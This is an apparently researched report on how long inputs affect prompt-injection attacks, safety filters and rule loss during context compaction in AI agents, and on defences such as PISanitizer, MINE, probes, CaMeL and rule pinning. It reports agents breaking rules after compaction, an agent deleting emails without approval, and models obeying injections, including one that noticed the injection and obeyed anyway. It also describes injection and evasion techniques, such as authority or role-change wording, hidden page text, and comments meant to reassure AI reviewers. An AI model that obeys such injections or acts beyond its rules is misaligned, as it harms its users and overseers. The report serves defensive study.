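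A second pass can remove many false alarms with little extra compute. Astroware suggests using its larger model to review cases where the smaller one is uncertain. With 488 windows per input and a false alarm rate of 0.1% per window, the smaller model flags about one window for every two harmless inputs, so the larger model has few to review. If it cleared 95% of these windows, the share of harmless inputs flagged would fall from 39% to about 2.4%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice because Astroware trained both models on the same examples, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

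A second pass of this kind can't recover what the first missed, because it reads only the flagged windows. The two-step method in *LongGuard* instead re-examines inputs that the filter didn't flag, which catches more harmful text but adds false alarms. A developer could combine the two by using sensitive settings for the first pass and a stronger model for the review, though the review would then have much more to read.

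A filter can also combine the scores of several windows instead of using only the highest one. Ronchetti averaged the two highest window scores, so a single odd window has less effect. This improved detection, but his longest input was about 6,500 tokens, and the harmful topic ran through the whole text. A lone injected sentence might raise the score of only one window, and averaging would then make the sentence easier to miss.

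Every method that reads the full text also takes time. Meta's detector needs 92 milliseconds per 512-token segment on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so the 1,954 segments in a million-token input would take about three minutes one after another. A smaller version would take 38 seconds but catches 88.7% of attacks, compared with 97.5% for the larger one at the same false alarm rate. Running segments in parallel is faster but needs more hardware. SubQ Savant starts answering a million-token input after about 10 seconds, so a slow filter could delay the start of the answer much longer than the model itself does.

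Astroware intends its overlapping windows mainly for monitoring that runs alongside the main model or after it. Such monitoring works for finding accounts that repeatedly break the rules, because the company can act on the result the next day. It is less useful when the model can send an email or delete a file before the filter finishes reading.

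## What happens in agents and services that work with long inputs?

An agent builds its own input as it works, so an error or injected instruction that gets in early can affect many later steps. An agent that shortens its history to save space may also lose the rules it was supposed to follow. Outside the laboratory, people have planted instructions for AI systems in web pages, program code and scientific papers, but there is little evidence that input length has caused harm.

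### How an agent's context fills

Each action an agent takes, such as opening a file, adds its result to the context that the model reads before the next action. If a coding agent fixing a bug opens 40 files of 5,000 tokens each and runs the tests 20 times, with 2,000 tokens of output each time, it adds 240,000 tokens to its context. Some of that text may come from strangers. For example, attackers can leave text in a server's security logs, and *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) showed that such text can mislead the models that analyse the logs.

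An injection that enters a 200-step run at step 5 is part of the input for the next 195 steps. If the model had an independent 1% chance of following it at each step, it would have an 86% chance of following it at least once. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that has ignored a sentence 50 times is likely to ignore it again. Bad content can also spread when a model copies a false statement into its plan or notes. The copy then looks like the model's own conclusion, and deleting the original no longer fixes the problem.

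### Accidental poisoning in a Pokémon-playing agent

*Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (2025) takes its example of accidental context poisoning from Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue.

Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built the agent. It summarised its actions every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns. It also kept a list of goals in its context.

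In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake he wants tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused the two versions and spent many hours trying to find the tea or give it to the guard.

That mistake came from the model's training rather than from a long input, but such mistakes can persist in the context. According to *Gemini 2.5*, false information sometimes spread to many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary, and could take a very long time to undo. The agent then pursued impossible goals or tried things that made no sense, such as walking in and out of a house to try to make a guard move.

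In Zhang's design, a second instance of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns and tried to point out false beliefs. But the reviewer read the same context as the player, which makes for a weak check when that context contains false notes. According to the report, the reviewer was one source of the agent's fixations.

In a later run, the prompt included instructions to play as a newcomer and disregard prior knowledge of the game. This prevented several mix-ups with other Pokémon games, but it may also have stopped the model from using correct knowledge.

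According to the report, the agent also tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. This observation comes from one game, with no error rates or matched run with a shorter context, so it can't show how much length adds to accidental poisoning.

### Injections early and late in a run

An attacker who controls one file or web page usually can't choose when an agent will read it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, an experiment from May 2026, tested whether the timing matters. It used 20 scenarios, each with a task that needed at most three tools, and placed an injection in the output of one tool call, from the first to the fifth. The table shows what GPT-4o-mini did in the 20 runs at each position.

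| Tool call with the injection | Followed it | Read it but didn't follow it | Finished before reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The injections' success rate fell from 60% to zero, mostly because the agent finished its task before reaching the injection. When it did reach the injection, it followed 12 of 18 at the first call, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. The model may have become more resistant as the run went on, but there were too few runs to tell.

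Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow injections at any position. When the injection was in the first tool's output, the model called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so the injection never entered its context. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and still did not follow the injection.

The injection's wording also seemed to matter. When the injection was in the first output, a plain instruction worked on GPT-4o-mini in 25% of runs, one that claimed authority worked in 60%, and one that gave the model a new role worked in 75%. With only 20 runs for each wording, none of the differences from the authority version was statistically significant.

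Allowing seven turns instead of five changed almost nothing because the tasks were short. An agent that works for hours reads far more tool outputs, so it would lose most of the protection of finishing early. The experiment can't show whether a model at step 200 would follow an injection it would have followed at step 1. *Divide and Inject* found in September 2026 that agents can also act on an instruction scattered through long content.

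### Rules that disappear in compaction

Even without an attacker, compaction (shortening an agent's history to fit the context window) can remove a rule before the agent takes the action the rule was meant to govern.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains a code repository under a rule against deleting release files unless a certain check has succeeded. As comments, logs and tool outputs pile up, the software that prepares the model's next input shortens the history. The last request is only to finish the cleanup, and the rule is no longer in the input.

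Santos-Grueiro calls the property that fails here policy-carriage integrity. An agent has it if, immediately before the model acts, every trusted rule that applies meets three conditions:

- The rule is present in the model's input.
- It doesn't permit anything that the original rule forbade.
- It still refers to the same people, objects, actions and conditions.

A summary can break the second condition by turning "delete only if the check succeeds" into "clean up when appropriate". It can break the third by keeping the rule's wording but applying it to a different repository.

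To test this, Santos-Grueiro took 1,672 snapshots of customer-service tasks and 324 of programming tasks from records of real agent runs in two frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands. He placed a rule either in a protected part of the input or in the ordinary history, then simulated having less space. The table shows how often the rule survived at different levels of pressure, which is the length of the history divided by the space available for it. At a pressure above 1, the history no longer fits.

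| Framework and method | Where the rule was | Pressure 0.5 | Pressure 0.75 | Pressure 1 | Pressure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | History | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps the start and end | History | 43% | 26% | 15% | 0% |
| OpenHands, rolling history | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, rolling history | History | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
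| OpenHands, summary | History | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The rule always survived when it was protected. When it was part of the ordinary history, most methods lost it as the pressure rose, though the OpenHands summary kept a weakened version. These results show that a rule can be lost or weakened under pressure, but not how often this happens. In the original runs, the pressure never exceeded 0.113.

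Losing a rule also didn't lead to unsafe actions in a separate test of 90 runs with five models. No model proposed a forbidden action, even in the 20 runs where the rule was missing or damaged. But the tool descriptions contained hints about the rule in all 90 runs, which may have been enough to keep the models safe. The models completed the task safely in only 60 runs. The other 30 ended in unusable output or an unnecessary refusal.

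*Governance Decay* (2026) found much more harm from compaction. The models never broke a rule when the full rule was in their context, but after a single compaction they broke it 30% of the time overall, and 59% of the time for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule only 37% of the time when it had never received it, so a bad summary can be worse than no rule at all. The paper attributes this to the summary making the pending task look normal while leaving out the reason not to do it.

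A follow-up test on another model, GLM, separated the effect of the missing rule from the effect of input length. GLM never broke the rule when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that left the rule out, GLM broke the rule 60% of the time, but it never did so when the same summary included the rule. The missing rule caused the violations, though 5,900 tokens is too short to show whether length would also have an effect in a much longer history.

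The effect of compaction also depends on the type of rule. It raised violations of an organisation's own policies from 0% to 50%, but violations of safety norms that models learn in training by only 6 percentage points. If compaction removes a company's refund rule from the context, the model has no other way to know it.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026) covers much longer inputs, forcing models with million-token windows to compact their histories at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Their task scores barely changed, but of three rules tracked through repeated compactions, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. An agent can recover the state of its task by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in the context.

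Rules seem to be lost fastest in the first compactions. If every compaction removed a third of the remaining rules, fewer than 2% would survive ten compactions, but about a third did. In records of real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would not detect the loss of those instructions.

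A larger window should help here, because the agent compacts its history less often. An agent that produces two million tokens of history would compact it about ten times with a 200,000-token window, but once or twice with a million-token one.

### Injections on real web pages

Laboratory tests don't show how much hostile text agents will encounter. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injections. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million.

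At that rate, an agent that filled its window with 100 random web pages would have a 0.08% chance of reading at least one injection. The true rate is higher, because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording and most other languages. Agents also don't read pages at random, and an attacker will choose pages that agents are likely to visit.

Two further search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table shows their aims, and some injections have more than one.

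| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many of these injections are attempts by site owners to keep AI systems away from their content. In the crawl, about 81% came from the site's operator rather than from a commenter or other contributor. Human visitors rarely notice them. About 70% were in places that browsers don't display, such as the technical headers sent with a page, and most of the rest used tricks such as tiny or low-contrast text.

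Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these injections work. They selected 100 injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They gave the models each page in four formats.

| Format | Followed the injection | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Page code (HTML) | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

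HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text. According to Khodayari and colleagues, the errors occurred because some pages didn't fit in the model's context window, and small models had the most trouble with long inputs. Failing to process a page doesn't show that a model resisted the injection on it, because the same model might obey the injection if it had a larger window or the page were a little shorter.

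The errors explain only a small part of the difference between formats, though. Without the runs that ended in errors, models followed the injection in about 0.3% of raw responses and 1.4% of HTML pages, still well below the 3.9% for plain text. The researchers suggest that a model can tell from page code that the text was hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like an ordinary part of the page. Plain text normally leaves out headers and comments, so some of the plain-text inputs may not have contained the injection. In that case, 3.9% understates how often models obeyed an injection they could read.

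Small models followed 8% of the injections in plain text, the highest rate of any group. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it.

### Malicious code in large files

In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, found an injection aimed at its own defences (Cloudflare, 2026). A customer's script contained thousands of lines of comments, in many languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Cloudflare then tested seven models on 100 scripts it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, with and without such comments added.

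| File size | Scripts | Detected, no added comments | Detected, 20 added comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94% | 99% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 71% | 64% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70% | 73% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 18% | 12% |

Detection fell sharply in files over 3 MB, but Cloudflare had truncated all of these files to fit the models' context windows, which held between 376 KB and about 2.8 MB. In some cases, the removed part may have contained the malicious code.

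Files under 376 KB fitted in every model's context window, and detection was close to 100%. Between 500 KB and 3 MB, some models received the whole file and others only part of it. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code in files that fitted, because harmless library code diluted their attention. This agrees with the tests of safety filters, but Cloudflare gives no separate detection rate for those files.

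The large scripts also differed from the small ones in more than size. They were different programs with big software libraries bundled in, and their malicious code may have been harder to recognise. Adding library code to one malicious script in stages would isolate the effect of size.

The results for individual models make dilution and truncation harder to separate. Without added comments, the model with the smallest window had the highest overall detection rate, at 90%, while the model with the largest had 62%. Even if the smallest-window model caught all 67 of the smaller scripts, it must have caught about 23 of the 33 largest ones after reading at most an eighth of each. Either that portion was often sufficient for detection, or the model flagged almost every script. These explanations can't be distinguished because the test included no harmless scripts.

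Cloudflare also reports that the comments worked best when they made up less than 1% of a file, where detection was 53%, compared with 67% without comments. File size probably explains much of this apparent advantage, because a given number of comments takes up a smaller share of a larger file, and models missed more of the large files anyway. Within each size group, adding 20 comments changed detection by about 7 points at most.

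### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

In another real case, journalists reported in 2025 that some scientific manuscripts contained hidden instructions. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such manuscripts on a preprint server, where researchers post papers before publication. Some contained a short demand for a positive review, and others a detailed outline of what the review should cover.

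The paper rejects the defence that these prompts were traps to expose reviewers who used AI improperly, because the prompts consistently favoured the authors. The real number of manuscripts with hidden prompts is probably higher, because the searches relied on typical wording and authors can remove the hidden text before posting their manuscripts publicly.

Authors can also influence AI reviewers without hiding anything. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports a study in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points.

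These manuscripts show that people with an ordinary motive will try to manipulate AI readers. Most papers take up only about 1% of a million-token window, so the manuscripts aren't evidence that a long window helps such attempts.

### Has input length caused a public incident?

In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) again ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models. But Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten based on the number of recorded incidents alone.

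OWASP's ranking gives three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to incident data, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security company Invicti. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful attacks become public. That is plausible, but attacks could also be rare, or victims may not notice them. Misinformation, in which a model's false output leads to a bad decision or action, ranked much higher in the incident data than in the vote. Some of those cases may involve accidental context poisoning.

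None of these sources traces a public attack to input length. The hidden prompts were in documents of ordinary length, the web survey tested injections in its own experiments, and Cloudflare measured the effect of large files in a test rather than a real breach.

In the nearest public case, which involved no attacker, an agent reportedly deleted emails from a user's real inbox in February 2026, and the user blamed compaction for losing an instruction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) demonstrates a similar failure, in which compaction dropped a user's constraint and the agent, told to continue, deleted ten emails without approval. If the user's account of the February case is right, length contributed to the loss of the instruction because the history had outgrown the available space, but the direct cause of the deletions was the missing instruction rather than diluted attention.

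To show that an attack succeeded because the input was long, an investigator would need the full context and would have to repeat the attack with less text around it. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a real incident.

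## Which defences hold up as inputs grow?

Only large general models used as filters and a probe inside the main model have done well at close to a million tokens. The probe detects harmful requests from users rather than injected instructions. Methods that clean the input stop most standard injections in inputs of up to about 20,000 tokens, but attackers who adapt to them get through much more often. Keeping untrusted text away from the model that takes actions should work at any length, but in one test it halved the number of tasks an agent completed.

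| Defence | Where it acts | Longest input tested | Result against attackers who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISanitizer | Deletes suspicious text from the input | About 20,000 tokens | At most 4% succeeded at first, 75–100% in a later test |
| MINE | Keeps only relevant text | About 4,700 words | 23% succeeded |
| Attention-head sharpening | Inside the safety filter | About 33,000 words in the main benchmark | Not tested |
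| Probes | Inside the main model | About 1.04 million tokens | 42% of disguised requests missed, on short inputs |
| CaMeL | Around the model | Typically a few hundred tokens | Only fixed attacks tested |
| Twin Agent | Around the model | Not reported | 4.7% succeeded |
| Pinned rules | In the software that builds the input | Histories up to four times the available space | Not tested |

### Deleting injected instructions

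PISanitizer, which Geng and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on the fact that instructions attract attention. Before the main model sees a document, a small open model (Llama-3.1-8B) cleans it in five steps:

1. The small model receives the document and an instruction to do whatever the document says.
2. It generates one token, and the program records how much attention that token gives to each token in the document.
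3. The program averages the attention over the heads in each layer and keeps the highest layer average for each token. This stops uninformative layers from hiding the ones that react to instructions.
4. It smooths these scores across neighbouring tokens and groups nearby peaks, because an instruction is usually a run of tokens.
5. If the highest score in the strongest group exceeds a threshold, the program deletes that group. It repeats the process up to five times in case there are several injections.

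The attacker faces a dilemma because wording that makes a model more likely to obey also tends to attract more attention from the cleaner. Across six tasks and six kinds of attack, the success rate was 27% to 100% without the defence and at most 4% with it. Cleaning took about 1.8 seconds per input and removed less than one token on average from harmless documents. Code completion was slightly worse under attack, probably because the cleaner also deleted some of the real code.

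Those harmless documents were mostly articles, reports and code, which contain few instructions. A cleaner that looks for instructions might delete much more from an email thread or a technical manual. It would also miss a false statement that contains no instruction.

Geng and colleagues tried six attacks designed to evade PISanitizer, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time. But in *PIArena*, a later study by the same group, attacks that adapt to the defence succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on four sets of long documents, almost as often as with no defence. The earlier results are therefore weak evidence of how well PISanitizer would withstand a determined attacker.

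The method would also have difficulty with million-token inputs. The small model's window holds 128,000 tokens, so covering a million would take at least eight passes. Even within that window, dilution could push the attention an instruction receives below the fixed threshold.

### Keeping only what is relevant

Phan and colleagues' defence, MINE, usually removes injections without looking for them. It keeps the sentences most relevant to the user's question and drops the rest.

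An embedding model first turns the question and each sentence into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. MINE then looks for the set of sentences with the highest value of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-s^2) - 0.4V$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen sentences, and $V$ is the embedding variance, which measures how far the sentences are from that average. The first term is the mutual information, which normally measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Under Phan and colleagues' simplifying assumption, it depends only on similarity.

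Suppose a set of sentences on the right topic has a similarity of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2. Its score is 0.51 minus 0.08, or 0.43. If adding an advertisement for shoes lowers the similarity to 0.75 and raises the variance to 0.35, the score falls to 0.27, so MINE ranks the set without the advertisement higher.

There are too many possible sets of sentences to check them all, so MINE starts with an equal weight for every sentence and adjusts the weights in 20 small steps to raise the score. It then keeps the sentences with the highest weights, five from a short passage and 40 from a long one.

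Phan and colleagues tested MINE on their 694 pairs of short and long passages. The long passages are about 4,000 words and add text on the same topic before and after the sentence with the answer. Both passages in a pair have the same question, answer and attacks, so the comparison is well controlled.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B. The columns for short and long inputs give averages over five standard attacks, and the "targeted" columns give results for an attack designed to get past MINE on the long inputs.

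| Defence | Attack success, short | Long | Long, targeted | Correct answers, short | Long | Long, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 75.5% | 98.9% | 39.4% | 29.9% | 2.9% |
| Repeating the request | 29.4% | 25.5% | 39.8% | 68.2% | 69.9% | 58.5% |
| RAGDefender, a clustering filter | 52.3% | 81.0% | 56.9% | 37.4% | 23.4% | 30.3% |
| INDIRECT-PIA, a trained detector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 69.0% | 72.1% | 23.2% |
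| MINE | 0.6% | 0.4% | 23.2% | 91.9% | 89.3% | 65.1% |

MINE worked as well against standard attacks on long inputs as on short ones. It was also the fastest of the three defences timed on long inputs, taking about 0.8 seconds including the model's answer, because the model had less text to process. INDIRECT-PIA stopped every attack, but with it the model could answer fewer than a quarter of the questions under the targeted attack.

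The targeted attack beat MINE more often on long inputs than on short ones, where it succeeded only 4.8% of the time. This may be because MINE keeps eight times as many sentences from a long input, which leaves more room for a hostile sentence that matches the topic.

The benchmark suits MINE because one sentence is enough to answer each question. The top 40 sentences would be a poor basis for summarising a long report or finding every error in a contract. A million tokens contain tens of thousands of sentences, and the one that answers the question might not be among those 40. Phan and colleagues also warn that the method may split code and tables badly.

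### Sharpening attention inside a filter

Safety filters miss harmful passages in long inputs partly because those passages get too little attention. *LongGuard* tests attention-head sharpening, a remedy that requires no retraining. The method divides the attention scores by a number $\tau$ below 1 before the softmax, but only in the few heads that respond most selectively to harmful text.

If a harmful token scores 6 higher than every other token in a 44,000-token input, it gets 0.9% of the head's attention. Setting $\tau = 0.5$ doubles the gap to 12 and raises the share to 79%. Sharpening favours whatever the head already scores highest, harmful or not, so the filter doesn't need the harmful passage's location.

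The best settings vary with length, so the researchers chose them separately for each filter, each range of lengths, and for prompts and responses. In use, the filter first runs normally. If its verdict is "unsafe", that verdict is final. Otherwise, the filter can check the input again with sharpened attention.

Sharpening raised the average score of six filters by 12.6 points across five benchmarks, against 21.8 points for chunking, which causes more false alarms as the pieces multiply. The gain was uneven:

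| Filter | Average gain from sharpening |
|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV2 | 28.1 points |
| NemotronGuardV3 | 26.8 points |
| LlamaGuard3 | 11.5 points |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 6.2 points |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 1.6 points |
| PolyGuard | 1.3 points |

The two Nemotron filters account for nearly three quarters of the total gain, while the two filters with the best original scores gained almost nothing. Sharpening therefore seems more useful for fixing a filter that performs poorly on long inputs than for improving a good one. Two of the five benchmarks contain only harmful inputs, so they can't show whether sharpening causes more false alarms.

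The revised filter reportedly uses about as much compute as the original. It could use more in a service where most inputs are harmless, because it may read an input twice whenever its first verdict is "safe".

### Probes that read the main model's state

A probe takes very little compute to run because it uses numbers the main model computes anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate their probes are over 10,000 times cheaper than using a language model as the filter. Only someone with access to the model's internal state can use a probe, which usually means the developer.

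Probes that averaged over the whole input failed at close to a million tokens unless the researchers trained them on long inputs. That training was expensive, so the researchers also looked for a design that could learn from short inputs alone.

One option is to use the highest-scoring token instead of an average, since harmless text can't lower a maximum. The table shows what happened.

| How the probe combines token scores | Unsafe recall, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
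|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted average | 12% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Highest token, trained that way | 99.6% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Highest token, trained with softmax | 100% | 1.9% | 44% |
| Highest token, 20 heads | 100% | 1.1% | 82% |
| Highest 10-token window | 97% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Taking the maximum token score solved dilution but caused false alarms, because each extra token is another chance for harmless text to score too high, just as each extra chunk is for a filter. Scoring windows of 10 tokens worked much better. The probe takes a weighted average within each window and uses the highest result, so one odd token has less effect and text outside the window can't dilute the signal.

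A second successful design came from AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically. It caught 95% of the long attacks with 1.7% false alarms.

Probes also work well combined with a language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent the 8% of cases where the probe's output was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

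Attackers can still evade the probes. On short inputs, the 10-token probe missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had disguised, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their main tests, including the ones with million-token inputs, covered only requests for help with cyberattacks, so we can't tell from these results whether a probe would find an injected instruction in a million tokens.

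### Separating instructions from data

All the defences above depend on a model or filter detecting something in the text. A different approach is to design the system so that a missed injection can do little harm.

Simon Willison proposed a defence called the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and acts but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that can't use tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that the privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's output by name but can't read it.

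The CaMeL system, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), develops this idea. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Anna's last email. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the privileged model turns such a request into a short program before the email is opened. The program might find the email, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the report there. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the program has already been written.

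The email could still contain a false address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks these labels against a policy and allows or blocks the call. For example, a policy could block sending the report to anyone who didn't already have access to it.

The planning model reads none of the untrusted text, whether there are 100 tokens of it or a million, so this protection doesn't depend on attention. This conclusion follows from the design rather than from tests on long inputs.

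Defences can make an agent much less useful. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, and on software repairs in which the bug report contained an injection.

| Tasks and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
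| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Strict separation | 0% | 0% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed half as many tasks. Hu and colleagues allowed it three attempts at a plan instead of the usual ten, which explains a small part of the loss, since its developers had reported about 35%. Planning in advance is also difficult when each step depends on the result of the last one. With strict separation, the model repairing the software received nothing from the bug report and fixed no bugs.

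Twin Agent relaxes the separation. One agent reads everything but can't act, and the other acts but learns about the untrusted text only through short hints, which could be up to 100 characters long in the software repair tasks. A detector screens each hint. Hu and colleagues argue that recent models are hard to manipulate with so little text. The design roughly doubled the cost of a repair, and completion of AgentDojo's tasks involving the messaging app Slack fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

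When the attacker knew the design, 11 of 232 repair runs ended in the harmful action. Repeating each of those 11 runs five times never produced the harmful action again. The researchers therefore attribute the original 11 to chance, but an attacker who can try many times may need only one success.

A 100-character hint is only about 25 tokens, no matter how much the first agent has read. But an agent that received a hint at each of 200 steps and kept them all would accumulate about 5,000 tokens of text that an attacker might have influenced. Hu and colleagues don't formally guarantee security, and they didn't test runs designed to be that long.

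### What separation can't protect

Separation protects actions better than answers. If a user asks for a summary of a report, the quarantined model has to write it, and an injection in the report can still distort it. An injection in a scientific paper can also inflate a model's review of it. Geng and colleagues similarly criticise CaMeL, saying that such defences don't apply to tasks like summarising and answering questions, and that accurate policies are hard to write.

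With a long input, the quarantined model may also miss or misread the relevant passage. A policy can stop a payment to an unapproved account, but it can't detect when the model copies the wrong amount from one of two genuine invoices.

Limiting an agent's permissions is simpler and works at any input length. An agent that summarises hotel reviews can't send a harmful email if it has no access to email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that broad permissions aren't enough when an agent does need email, because an injection can use that access to send out private data. It recommends also checking where the data in each message came from. This is sound advice, but it comes with no measurement of how much harm it prevents in long inputs.

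### Managing what goes into the context

Some direct evidence supports retrieving less text. When Phan and colleagues kept only the five sentences most similar to the question, 7.6% of attacks on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded, compared with 70.5% with the full passage. On Qwen3-30B, the rate was 10.6%, compared with 76.5%. The passages were short, so the benefit at a million tokens is an extrapolation. The selection also has to be good, since *LongGuard* found that shortening an input at random made filters miss more.

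*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* also suggests removing untrusted text once the agent has used it. For example, an agent could turn a customer's message into a database query and then drop the message before writing the answer. In a long run, this would stop an early injection from influencing hundreds of later steps. This is advice rather than a tested result, and dropping the text wouldn't remove any false information the agent had already copied into its notes.

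Repeating the user's request after the document costs few extra tokens, but the results are mixed. Geng and colleagues measured attack success with inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens:

| Task | No defence | Request repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about research papers | 92% | 77% |
| Questions across several documents | 66% | 46% |
| Code completion | 73% | 68% |
| Summarising government reports | 97% | 98% |
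| Summarising news | 91% | 98% |
| Matching a summary to its source | 27% | 42% |

Repeating the request helped with both kinds of question but not with summaries. Attacks optimised by an algorithm succeeded at least 92% of the time on every task despite the repetition. Repeating a request also serves a different purpose from repeating a safety rule. The warning that nearly stopped many-shot jailbreaking supports repeating safety rules, but other warnings failed against injections in long documents.

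Pinning means keeping a rule in a protected part of the input, so that compaction can't remove or rewrite it. Santos-Grueiro tested this in five simulated agent set-ups, with histories of roughly half to four times the available space. Every method kept the rules while the history fitted. Once the history overflowed, cutting off old text or replacing it with a running summary failed in 7 of 10 moderate cases and all 10 severe ones. Pinning the rules or copying them unchanged into each new input never failed.

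These tests show that the rules stay in the input, but not that the model follows them. Still, *Governance Decay* found that a model stopped breaking a rule when the summary included it, so keeping the rules probably helps. The rules also take up very little of a million-token window.

Santos-Grueiro recommends further safeguards, which he presents as a design rather than a proven improvement. The software should reserve space for the rules, check before each step that they all fit, and stop if they don't. A separate program should then compare each proposed action with the rules. This would work even if the model ignored a pinned rule, but only for rules precise enough for a program to apply, such as a ban on deleting certain files. It couldn't enforce an instruction to use good judgement with customers' data.
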